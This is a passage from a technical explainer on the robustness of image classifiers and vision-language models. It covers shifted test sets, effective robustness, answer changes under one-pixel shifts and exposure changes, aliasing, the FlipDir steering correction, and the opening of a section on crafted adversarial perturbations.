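Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the loss to the way the new set was matched to the old one. The sets were matched on selection frequency, the share of workers who accept a label for a picture, which is a noisy measurement when only a few workers see each picture. Suppose 70% of all workers would call a blurry cat a tabby. If nine of the ten who see it say yes, it enters the new set as a 90% picture. A pool with many mediocre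 photographs produces many such overestimates, so the new set can be harder even when its measured frequencies match those of the old one. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for this bias, the researchers could not account for about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point loss, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

This makes ImageNetV2 weaker evidence that networks fail on photographs just because they are new. The loss still matters, though. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets, so the harder pictures seem to lower accuracy more for networks than for careful human labellers.

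ObjectNet deliberately differs from ImageNet by showing objects in unusual poses and rooms, such as a frying pan on a bed. Taori and colleagues used the 113 ObjectNet classes that match ImageNet labels. Some of ObjectNet's labels are questionable, but they note that a later check still found a substantial loss of accuracy after allowing for this. As with ImageNetV2, networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on ObjectNet. ImageNet accuracy explains 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy on the scale they use for the fit.

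### Photographs kept because a network failed

ImageNet-A produces by far the lowest scores. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected its 7,500 photographs from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They limited it to 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing them is plainly wrong, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than an understandable mix-up between two breeds of terrier.

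The researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every photograph. They discarded the photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the right label a probability above 15%. They also allowed each type of confusion at most fifteen times, because some, such as confusion between Persian cats and lynxes, would otherwise have filled the set. Finally, they picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed a first filter, 1,452 made the automatic shortlist, and 80, about one in a thousand, entered the test set.

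DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the pictures in ImageNet-A, labelled about 2% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on ImageNet's own pictures of the same 200 classes. Wrong answers can also come with very high confidence. One network labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the answers changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

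Because of this selection, the 2% is not an estimate of everyday error. Suppose a ResNet-50 labels 9,000 of 10,000 cat photographs correctly, and a tester keeps only the 1,000 it got wrong. Its accuracy on those is 0%. A second network also labels 9,000 correctly, including 200 of the pictures the first got wrong, so it scores 20% on the tester's set. Both networks are 90% accurate on the full collection. The low score therefore measures how much the second network's mistakes overlap with the first's. Given that overlap, someone who finds a picture that one network mislabels can expect others to mislabel it too.

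Selecting pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong also distorts comparisons between networks. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy expected from guessing among its 200 labels. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Bigger networks and small design changes therefore look very effective on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues report accuracy of 1.9% for ResNet-34 and 6.1% for the larger ResNet-152. Adding a component that reweights a network's internal features raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy by about 10 points on ImageNet-A but by less than 1 point on ordinary pictures.

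### Accuracy beyond what the old test predicts

Since better networks do better on almost every shifted set, a high score there may say nothing special about robustness. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a quantity they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy predicted from the original set

The prediction comes from standard networks, which are trained only on ImageNet's usual training pictures and without any special method for robustness. According to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a network with 80% accuracy on the original set should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. Another network with 85% on the original set should score about 74.2%. If it does, its effective robustness is zero, even though it is more accurate than the first network on the new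 pictures.

Taori and colleagues fit their lines to the log-odds of each accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)), rather than to the accuracy p, because the lines fit better on this scale. It also makes a step from 98% to 99% much larger than one from 50% to 51%, which reflects how hard the last errors are to remove.

EfficientNet-L2, trained with the help of 300 million extra pictures, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A standard network that accurate would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5. The difference, 1.1 points, is its effective robustness, so most of the expected loss remained.

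A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and shifted sets, if accuracy falls more on the original set. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set when the method is applied to a given network. A useful method needs to improve both kinds of robustness.

### What 204 networks gained

Using these two measures, Taori and colleagues tested their 204 networks under 213 conditions, collecting about a billion answers. The networks included 78 standard ones, 86 that used methods meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. When accuracy on ImageNetV2 was plotted against accuracy on the original ImageNet test set, the standard networks lay almost exactly on one line. Changing a network's design made it more accurate, but hardly more robust than its accuracy predicted.

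Most of the special methods did no better. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with crafted noise to teach a network to resist such noise, was the clearest disappointment. On ImageNetV2, the effective robustness of these networks ran from about −0.5 to +1.4 points. The network at the top of that range, a ResNet-50, averaged 47.0% accuracy under the study's crafted-noise attacks, barely below its 47.9% on clean pictures. But a standard ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of the same clean pictures correctly, so it would be a much better choice for ordinary cat photographs.

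Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 against crafted noise, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 1.31% to 2.69%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes fell from 89.2% to 81.9%.

Adversarial training helped more with video. In two of the test sets, each video frame is grouped with up to 20 similar frames around it, and a network's answer counts as correct only if it labels every frame correctly. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. Resistance to tiny crafted changes seems to also help with the tiny changes between frames. Even so, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second, because their accuracy on the standard test set was so much lower.

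Taori and colleagues examined whether developers could test networks on simulated degradation or crafted noise instead of new photographs. They checked whether networks that did unexpectedly well on the artificial tests also did unexpectedly well on the natural ones. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Natural test set | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with crafted noise |
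|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, first set | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, second set | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The two artificial tests predict performance on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet poorly, and performance on video frames somewhat better. Even where an artificial test does correlate with a natural one, training on a corruption may not help on the natural test. Taori and colleagues trained a network on pictures with altered colour saturation. When they changed the saturation, it lost only 1 point, while an ordinary network lost 12. On the video test with neighbouring frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

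Some methods helped on only one test set, so results from a single set can mislead. For example, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on the second set of single video frames by 6.3 percentage points, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was slightly negative.

### More pictures or more varied pictures?

Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about 1.5 points. These gains are small for the amount of data, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing (−0.23 points).

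To find out what the extra data contributed, Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Training on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes gave the same result. So adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't seem to increase robustness, which makes variety the likelier cause of the gains. The experiment can't settle this, because all of its training sets were smaller than ImageNet and size may start to matter only in larger sets.

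Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, so a cat might appear as a bronze statue. Networks trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, one that combined adversarial training with a step for removing noise from its internal values reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its starting network. This is the main exception to the poor record of adversarial training on natural shifts. DeepAugment makes distorted training pictures by disturbing the inner workings of an image-processing network. It reached 11.2 points when combined with a second method of varying the pictures, but gained nothing on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

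The 29.1 points have two possible explanations. The networks may have learned what a cat looks like well enough to recognise one in bronze, or their training pictures may already have included statues and drawings of cats. Taori and colleagues raised this problem because they didn't know how many such renditions the Instagram collection contained, and they asked its makers for more information. Until someone counts them, we can't tell how much of the score reflects generalisation and how much reflects what social media users happened to post.

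OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Without any training on ImageNet's training set, its largest version was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-101, and far more accurate on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. This is a large effective robustness by the definition above, and no network in the 2020 comparison had shown one across so many natural sets. But captioned web pictures include cartoons, toys, statues and cats in Christmas hats, so pictures unlike ImageNet's may be no different from those CLIP was trained on.

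Newly made pictures offer a partial check, because CLIP cannot have been trained on them. On the edited photographs described earlier, CLIP lost more points than ResNet-50, both to the complex backgrounds in ImageNet-E and to the edits in *LANCE*. This suggests that prior exposure explains part of CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R, but it is far from decisive, because CLIP also started with lower accuracy on the unedited photographs and the edits tested a different kind of change. A better test would be to remove the renditions from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much of the gain remains.

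A model can recognise a cat in a Santa hat either because it generalises or because it has seen many such cats in training. The difference matters when the cat wears a costume that nobody has yet photographed and put online, because the model then has to generalise.

These test sets are harder to use for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 because the pictures have been public for years. A model trained on web data may have seen them, so a high score could partly reflect memory. Newer studies often make new alterations and count how many answers change instead. The flip rates of the two small Qwen models described earlier show that small changes can still alter the answers of models trained on broad data, though these rates can't be compared directly with accuracy losses on new photographs.

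## Why can a one-pixel shift or a slight change of exposure alter the answer?

A one-pixel shift hides and adds almost nothing in a photograph, so a network should handle it more easily than a hat. The design of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 even seems to guarantee this. Such a network slides small filters over the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter's results form a grid, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern appears, such as at the tip of an ear. If the cat moves one pixel to the right, so do the high values. Many networks finish by averaging each map over all positions, and that average doesn't depend on where the high values are, so the logits should stay the same.

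Training seems to offer further protection. Developers usually crop each picture at random every time they use it, so the network is trained on the same cat in many positions. This is a common form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the original pictures.

Neither the design nor the training works as well as one would expect.

### How often a single pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, each in two versions that differed by a one-pixel shift or enlargement. They made the pairs in four ways. In the "crop" protocol, they cut a random square from the photograph and resized it to the network's input size, then repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. For the other three protocols, they shrank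 the whole photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and placed it in a larger frame. They then moved it one pixel on a black background, moved it one pixel on a background filled in from nearby colours, or enlarged it in place by one pixel.

The table shows how often the top label changed under two of the protocols. Where there are two figures, they are for versions of the same network from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras.

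| Network | Crop moved by one pixel | Small picture on black moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.2% / 5% | 18% / 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% / 14% | 20% / 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch only) | 6.8% | 19% |

Within each protocol, every picture got the same kind of one-pixel change, and nobody searched for a shift that would alter the network's answer. A person can't see the difference between the two versions of a picture.

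The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from shrunken pictures in a frame, which look unlike most of ImageNet. The crop figures of 5% to 14% are a better guide to ordinary photographs. Under the crop protocol, the probability of the original top label moved by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Since most pictures kept their label, the probability must have moved a great deal for some of those that didn't, so not all the changes were near-ties between two labels.

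### Keeping every second value

The argument that convolution makes position irrelevant omits subsampling. To save computation, networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps by keeping only some of the values, for example every second one in each direction. The step size is called the stride.

Azulay and Weiss explain the consequence with a detector that fires only when a part of an object lies exactly at its centre. If that part is the tip of the cat's ear, the full feature map has a single 1 at the ear and zeros elsewhere, so its total is 1 wherever the cat sits. If only the even positions are kept, the total is still 1 when the ear is at position 6. Moving the cat one pixel puts the ear at position 7, so the 1 is discarded and the total becomes 0.

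Suppose this total adds 3 to the "tabby" logit while the ear is at an even position, and "tabby" leads "Egyptian cat" by 2. The shift removes that 3, so "tabby" now trails by 1 and the classifier's answer changes to "Egyptian cat". A real network has many detectors whose gains and losses partly cancel, which is presumably why most one-pixel shifts don't change the label.

Networks subsample several times, and the effect accumulates. If each step halves the resolution, the output is certain to stay the same only for shifts by multiples of four pixels after two steps, and multiples of eight after three. Azulay and Weiss put the combined subsampling factor for InceptionResNetV2 at 60 in each direction, so only one in 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible shifts is sure to leave the result exactly unchanged.

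A detector whose response falls off gradually avoids the problem. Suppose it gives 1 at the ear and 0.5 at the positions on either side. With the ear at position 6, positions 4, 6 and 8 contain 0, 1 and 0. With the ear at position 7, they contain 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The individual values differ, but the total is 1 in both cases.

The general condition that guarantees a stable total is called shiftability. A feature map r is shiftable if the values at the kept positions xᵢ are enough to reconstruct the value at every position x:

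r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here B is a fixed formula that says how much each kept value contributes to its neighbours. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = K × Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the sum of B over all positions and doesn't depend on where the cat is. The left side is the total of the full map, which a shift can't change. The total of the kept values on the right therefore can't change either.

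For a map to be shiftable, the network must keep at least two values for each cycle of the map's fastest variation. This condition comes from the sampling theorem, a classic result in signal processing. A lone spike contains much faster variation than a broad hill. If the network keeps too few values, fast variation shows up as a slower pattern that wasn't in the original map. This effect is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

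Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the values at different depths of three networks to find where the sensitivity to shifts arises. A one-pixel shift changed the answers of classifiers trained on early layers less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in deeper layers.

### Blurring before discarding

Engineers have long dealt with aliasing by blurring a signal before they subsample it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, built this step into standard networks. His example is a row of eight values, which could be a line across a tabby's stripes:

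0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

A common layer called max-pooling keeps the larger value of each successive pair. Given a row of stripes with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, it outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. If the stripes move by one position, each pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the layer outputs 1, 1, 1, 1. The output no longer shows the stripes, and its total has doubled from 2 to 4.

Zhang splits the layer into two operations. The first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 (treating the row as a loop). The second keeps every other value. He inserts a blur between them that replaces each value with a weighted average, giving a weight of ½ to the value itself and ¼ to each neighbour. The output is then 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. These are much closer to each other than the outputs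 without the blur, and both add up to 3.

On ImageNet, blurring made ResNet-50 more likely to give the same answer for two different shifts of an image. Three increasingly strong blurs raised the share of matching answers by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is surprising because blurring discards detail.

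In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) cut 200 objects out of photographs and placed each one at every possible position on a white background, producing 6.5 million pictures. They then compared the internal values that standard networks and Zhang's versions computed for each position. In the standard networks, the similarity between positions rose and fell in a regular grid, as expected from subsampling, and the blur in Zhang's versions removed most of that grid.

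Blurring did little for larger shifts. With small objects, the average similarity to the same object in the top left corner was 0.921 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.909 for the blurred version, where 1 means no difference. Both versions also still encoded position clearly, since a simple classifier using only their final values could tell whether an object was in the left or right half of the picture about 99% of the time.

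Azulay and Weiss found that the blurred networks still changed their label for about 15% of the small framed pictures after a one-pixel shift. Their explanation is that blurring solves the problem only for a network made entirely of weighted sums. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which can create new sharp spikes after the blur. They illustrate this with a detector response at two neighbouring positions:

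| Step | Part at position 4 | Part at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value kept | 0, 4, 4, 0 (total 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (total 8) |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 6, 0, 0 (total 6) |

The blur makes the totals agree after subsampling. But the threshold then gives a different result for two 4s than for one 6, so the answer again depends on whether the part lies at an odd or even position.

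A network without subsampling avoids this problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Shifting a picture never changed the network's answer, and the network was about as accurate as a similar one with subsampling. But for pictures of ordinary size, leaving out subsampling takes too much computation to be practical.

### Why training on shifted pictures isn't enough

Training on random crops rewards a network for giving the same answer to shifted copies of its training pictures, but not to shifted copies of other kinds of pictures. Photographers tend to take similar pictures of the same subject. In ImageNet, nearly every Tibetan terrier appears in close-up with its face in the centre. A network can learn to handle small shifts of these close-ups without learning to do the same for pictures of a terrier at the far end of a garden.

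Azulay and Weiss tested this by varying the size of the framed pictures. When the picture almost filled the frame, as in training, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. When the picture was about 100 pixels wide, the rate was around 30% for the more modern networks.

The frame itself might have caused the changes, so they also ran a test without it. They used ResNet-50's internal values to measure how similar each ordinary crop was to its ten nearest neighbours among the training pictures. A one-pixel shift changed almost no labels among the crops most similar to their neighbours, but nearly 30% among the least similar.

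Networks are also more confident about typical pictures, which by itself makes their answers less likely to change. Confidence explains some of the pattern, but similarity to the training pictures predicted the changes better. If this explanation is right, a one-pixel shift should rarely change the answer for a close-up of a bare-headed tabby. It should do so more often for the same tabby in a pirate costume, half hidden behind a cushion, although nobody has tested that case.

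Adding a new kind of altered picture to the training data helps mainly with pictures of that kind. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained on shrunken pictures with black borders became more stable on shrunken pictures. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that it had learned a general rule about shifts.

### Newer networks and real movement

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested later designs that might be expected to do better, some because they were trained on far more pictures and others because they were designed to resist shifts. Using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel window one pixel across a 256-pixel picture, so that one column of pixels left the window and a new one entered.

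Their models include OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled pictures. AFC is a convolutional network whose output is mathematically guaranteed not to change under a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other. The table shows how often the label changed.

| Model | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Worst shift at size 9 |
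|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

OpenCLIP is no steadier than ResNet-50, so a huge training set alone doesn't solve the problem. DINOv2's and ConvNeXt-L's answers change less than half as often as ResNet-50's. AFC does best, but its guarantee doesn't cover the new pixels that a real camera movement brings into view.

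Many newer models, including DINOv2, are vision transformers. They cut the picture into squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each square into one list of numbers. This is also a kind of subsampling, with a stride as wide as the square. When the picture moves sideways by one pixel, every square loses one column of pixels and gains another.

Shifman and Weiss also report a much higher figure, for changes in a picture's representation rather than its label. They found that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of pictures. They used each model's internal values to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match. For DINOv2, one did for 37.6% of pictures. Among 1,300 pictures of tabbies, many are almost equally similar, so a small change in the internal values can change the match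 with little risk of changing the label "tabby". The figure matters for image search but is weak evidence about classification.

One remedy changes which part of the picture the network receives, without changing the network itself. A fixed formula scores every possible crop, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring one. When the camera moves by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the formula usually picks the same one and the network receives identical pixels. A filter of random numbers worked about as well for scoring as a simple detector of prominent regions, so the formula doesn't need to find the animal. With this method, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for about 1.3% of pictures instead of 6.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5%.

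A classifier's answer can change between similar video frames as the camera and the animal move. Shankar, Dave and colleagues built two test sets of such frames for *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), and Taori and colleagues later used them to measure effective robustness. The sets contain 57,897 frames in 3,139 groups, and human experts checked that the frames in each group looked alike. When a single wrong label in a group counted as a failure, the median classifier's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one set and 10 on the other.

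Aliasing can explain only part of the loss, because neighbouring frames differ in more than position. The animal may turn its head, or the frame may blur. Shankar and colleagues also tested three object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. The detectors' median score fell by 14 points, and some of the errors were in location.

A program that labels a film of a cat could reduce such errors by taking a majority vote across frames, but this isn't possible when a program must react immediately to a single frame.

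### Shifted pictures and vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the picture through an image network, often a vision transformer, and a language model then uses its output to answer. A small shift that changes the image network's output can therefore change the answer.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested two hosted models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 pictures with short-answer questions. They made eight versions of each picture by shifting it 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right. The strip pushed off one edge reappeared at the other. GPT-4o's answer changed on 8% of the shifted versions, and at least one of the eight shifts changed its answer for 19% of the pictures. The figures for Gemini were 7% and 17%.

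The flips are concentrated in a minority of pictures, on which several shifts change the answer. Only 19% of the pictures flipped at least once, compared with the 49% (1 − 0.92⁸) expected if each of the eight versions of every picture had an independent 8% chance of a flip.

The effect of a shift also depends on the question. In a larger test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at least one shift changed the answer for 31% of questions about counting and 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. A shift is therefore probably more likely to change the answer to "How many of these cats are wearing hats?" than to "Is this a living room?"

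Models that sample their words at random can change their answer even when the picture stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned this sampling off unless they stated otherwise. Wani and colleagues avoided it in their February 2026 study by having the model assign a probability to each listed answer and taking the highest. The shifts still changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, and at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer on 16.8% of the pictures. This is close to the result for GPT-4o, so random sampling isn't needed to explain flips at this rate.

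Wani and colleagues also compared the model's internal values before and after each change. A shift moved them by about 4% of the typical distance between two unrelated pictures, while writing a misleading instruction on the picture moved them by 78%. The study's claim that a model can keep its answer while its representation changes substantially therefore applies mainly to the written instructions. Because a plain shift moves the internal values so little, it flips the answer only if a decision boundary is nearby.

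Larger models in this study were more accurate but no steadier. Gemma-3's accuracy rose from 47% to 53% between its 4B and 12B versions (4 and 12 billion weights). The share of pictures on which at least one of the study's changes flipped the answer also rose between these versions, from 47% to 67%. Those changes include the written instructions, so the increase isn't all due to shifts and rotations.

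A low flip rate isn't always a good sign. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B had the lowest of the eight models but answered only 33% of the questions correctly. A model that ignored the picture and relied on the question alone would have a flip rate of zero.

### Exposure and the long answer

A change of exposure moves nothing in the picture, but it can alter the answer without aliasing, even in a linear classifier. Suppose the weighted sum of the pixels is 4 for "tabby" and 1 for "Egyptian cat", and the classifier adds constants of 0 and 2.5, giving logits of 4 and 3.5. If the picture gets darker and every pixel value falls to 70%, the weighted sums shrink to 2.8 and 0.7 but the constants stay the same. The logits are now 2.8 and 3.2, so the answer changes to "Egyptian cat", although the stripes are still there and just as bright relative to the rest of the picture. Deep networks contain many such constants.

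In September 2026, *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* reported how often a change in exposure alters the answers of recent vision-language models. The questions were illustrated physics problems that require several steps of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Pictures on which the answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
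| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The changes, which the study calls subtle, are much larger than the crafted noise in the usual tests. They range from 0.45 to 0.65 of a photographic stop in either direction. A change of 0.65 stops either multiplies the light by 2^0.65, or about 1.6, or reduces it to about 64% of the original. A person would notice this with the two pictures side by side, but it would rarely affect how they solved the problem.

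These models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a small change many chances to take effect. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text it uses for the following step.

Suppose a model describing the cat gives "striped" a probability of 51% and "grey" 49%, and a darker picture moves 2 percentage points from "striped" to "grey". If the model always takes the likelier token, it now writes "grey", and every later step builds on that word. The model may go on to consider grey breeds and never return to tabbies.

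In the study's example, Qwen3-VL-8B had to predict a robot's next action from a photograph. Its two answers began with identical text, then one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task". Neither phrase is wrong, but the answers ended with different predictions.

The researchers looked for such points of divergence in answers that had flipped. They compared the next token for the original and altered pictures after the same preceding text. Whenever the tokens differed, they gave both runs the same token and continued. They found 2,775 divergent tokens and 88,071 matching ones. The gap in probability between the two most likely tokens was below 0.3 for 93% of the divergent tokens but only 11.7% of the matching ones.

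The texts therefore diverge at close calls, but only about one in five tokens with a gap below 0.3 diverged. The comparison also doesn't show which divergences changed the final answer.

For short answers, a model's confidence on the original picture is a good guide to stability. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and stability for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Confidence was almost useless for long answers, where the chance of a flip stayed between 48% and 60% whatever the model's margin on the original picture. This is probably because a long answer contains many decisions, and the model can be confident in some while others are nearly tied.

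### What the flip rates count

The figures of 9.6% and 21.7% are percentages of pictures, not the chance that one change of exposure alters the answer. According to the study's appendix, each picture had fifteen randomly chosen exposures. A picture appears to count as flipped if any of its fifteen versions got a different answer.

The rate for a single change must be lower than the published figure, unless the answer changed in all fifteen versions of every affected picture. If it changed in only one version of each, the rate per version would be about 0.6% (9.6%/15) for GPT-5.5 and 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The true rates lie between these and the published figures.

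Random sampling is a more serious problem. The two open models, Qwen and Gemma, always chose the most likely token, and when the researchers repeated one complete test, all 1,040 answers were the same. These models' flips therefore come from the changed pictures. For the hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers say only that they used deterministic settings "where available". They report no control in which they sent the same unaltered picture several times.

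Over fifteen attempts, random variation in a model's answers could produce many flips. If a hosted model had a 1% probability of answering differently each time it received the same picture, 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%, of the pictures would count as flipped after fifteen requests, even with no change of exposure. That is more than the entire flip rate for GPT-5.5. A probability of 1.6% would produce the rate for Claude Opus 4.8.

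Long answers can be sensitive to disturbances even smaller than a random draw. When the researchers recomputed part of their correction method on a graphics processor, the result matched the earlier one to about one part in a million. Differences that small could still shift the method's score by several points, because some tokens were almost tied.

Some evidence suggests that the flips aren't pure noise. GPT-5.5 flipped on 41 pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped on 31 of them, compared with about 20 expected if the two models' flips were unrelated. But when one model is nearly evenly split between answers to a question, others probably are too, and random sampling flips those answers most easily. The overlap therefore shows that the answers to some questions flip easily, but not whether the changes to the pictures or random sampling flipped them.

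The hosted models' results are therefore best treated as upper limits on the effect of exposure in this test. They also don't show that GPT-5.5 is steadier than Claude Opus 4.8, because the two services may differ in how much their answers vary from one request to the next. The study notes that more accurate models flipped less, which seems to contradict Wani and colleagues. However, it compares four models from four makers, while Wani and colleagues compare larger and smaller versions of the same model, which is a better way to test the effect of size.

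### Steering the answer back

The same study proposes a correction called FlipDir, short for flip-direction steering. It is based on the observation that changes which flip the answer move the model's internal values about as far as changes which don't (15.2 and 15.6 on average), but in different directions. If the harmful directions are known, a program can weaken them while the model writes.

To find them, the researchers collect pairs of pictures, each made up of an original and an altered version that flipped the answer. They record the model's internal values for each picture just before it starts to write (4,096 numbers in Qwen3-VL-8B) and subtract one list from the other within each pair. They then calculate the eight directions that best summarise these differences. In one setting, the eight directions captured about half of the total squared difference, compared with about 5% for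 random numbers.

While the model answers a new question, the program watches the gap between the two likeliest tokens. Once the gap drops below 0.3, it adjusts the internal values h at each step until the gap exceeds 0.7:

h′ = h − α U Uᵀ h

Here U holds the eight directions, U Uᵀ h is the part of h that lies along them, and α sets how much of that part to remove. For example, if there were only two internal values, 3 and 4, and the harmful direction lay along the first, α = 0.5 would change them to 1.5 and 4. The model then recomputes the next token. The extra work is about 8% of the arithmetic needed to write the answer.

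When a change of exposure flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answer to a physics problem, FlipDir restored the original answer in 64.5% of cases. It also changed the answer on 12.1% of the altered pictures where the answer hadn't flipped, and on 12.6% of the unaltered pictures. For Gemma-3-12B, it restored 50% of the flipped answers and changed about 30% of the answers in each of the other two groups.

Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how common flips are. For Qwen, it restores more answers than it disturbs only if more than about 16% of the altered pictures would otherwise flip, because 0.645 × 16% is roughly equal to 0.121 × 84%. The study's test set has a much larger share of flips because the researchers searched for them. In everyday use, where flips may be rarer, the correction could disturb more answers than it restores.

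FlipDir is meant to restore the model's answer to the original picture, even if that answer was wrong.

The researchers combined restoration and preservation into one score and used it to compare FlipDir with three other methods on two models, testing each model on nine combinations of task and visual change. FlipDir scored highest in all 18 cases, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.8 points. Part of this lead may come from tuning, because the researchers chose FlipDir's settings separately for each case on held-out data but ran at least two of the other methods with their recommended settings.

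The directions also depend on the kind of change. When the researchers used directions calculated for smudges on a robot's camera lens to correct exposure changes in the physics problems, Qwen's score fell from 78.3 to 71.5. A user would therefore need to know which kind of change to expect. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, so the researchers could test it on the two open models but not on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

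## How is a perturbation crafted to mislead a classifier?

A shift or a change of exposure alters the answer only if it happens to push the picture across a nearby decision boundary. Someone who has the network's weights can instead compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the right answer less likely. Changing all the pixel values slightly in those directions can change the network's answer from a confident "tabby cat" to "desktop computer" while the picture looks the same to a person.

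### Making the loss as large as possible

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For classifiers it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. If the classifier gives "tabby cat" 70.5%, the loss is 0.35, and if it gives only 10%, the loss is 2.3. Training changes the weights to make the loss small. To craft a perturbation, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to make the loss large:

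maximise J(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

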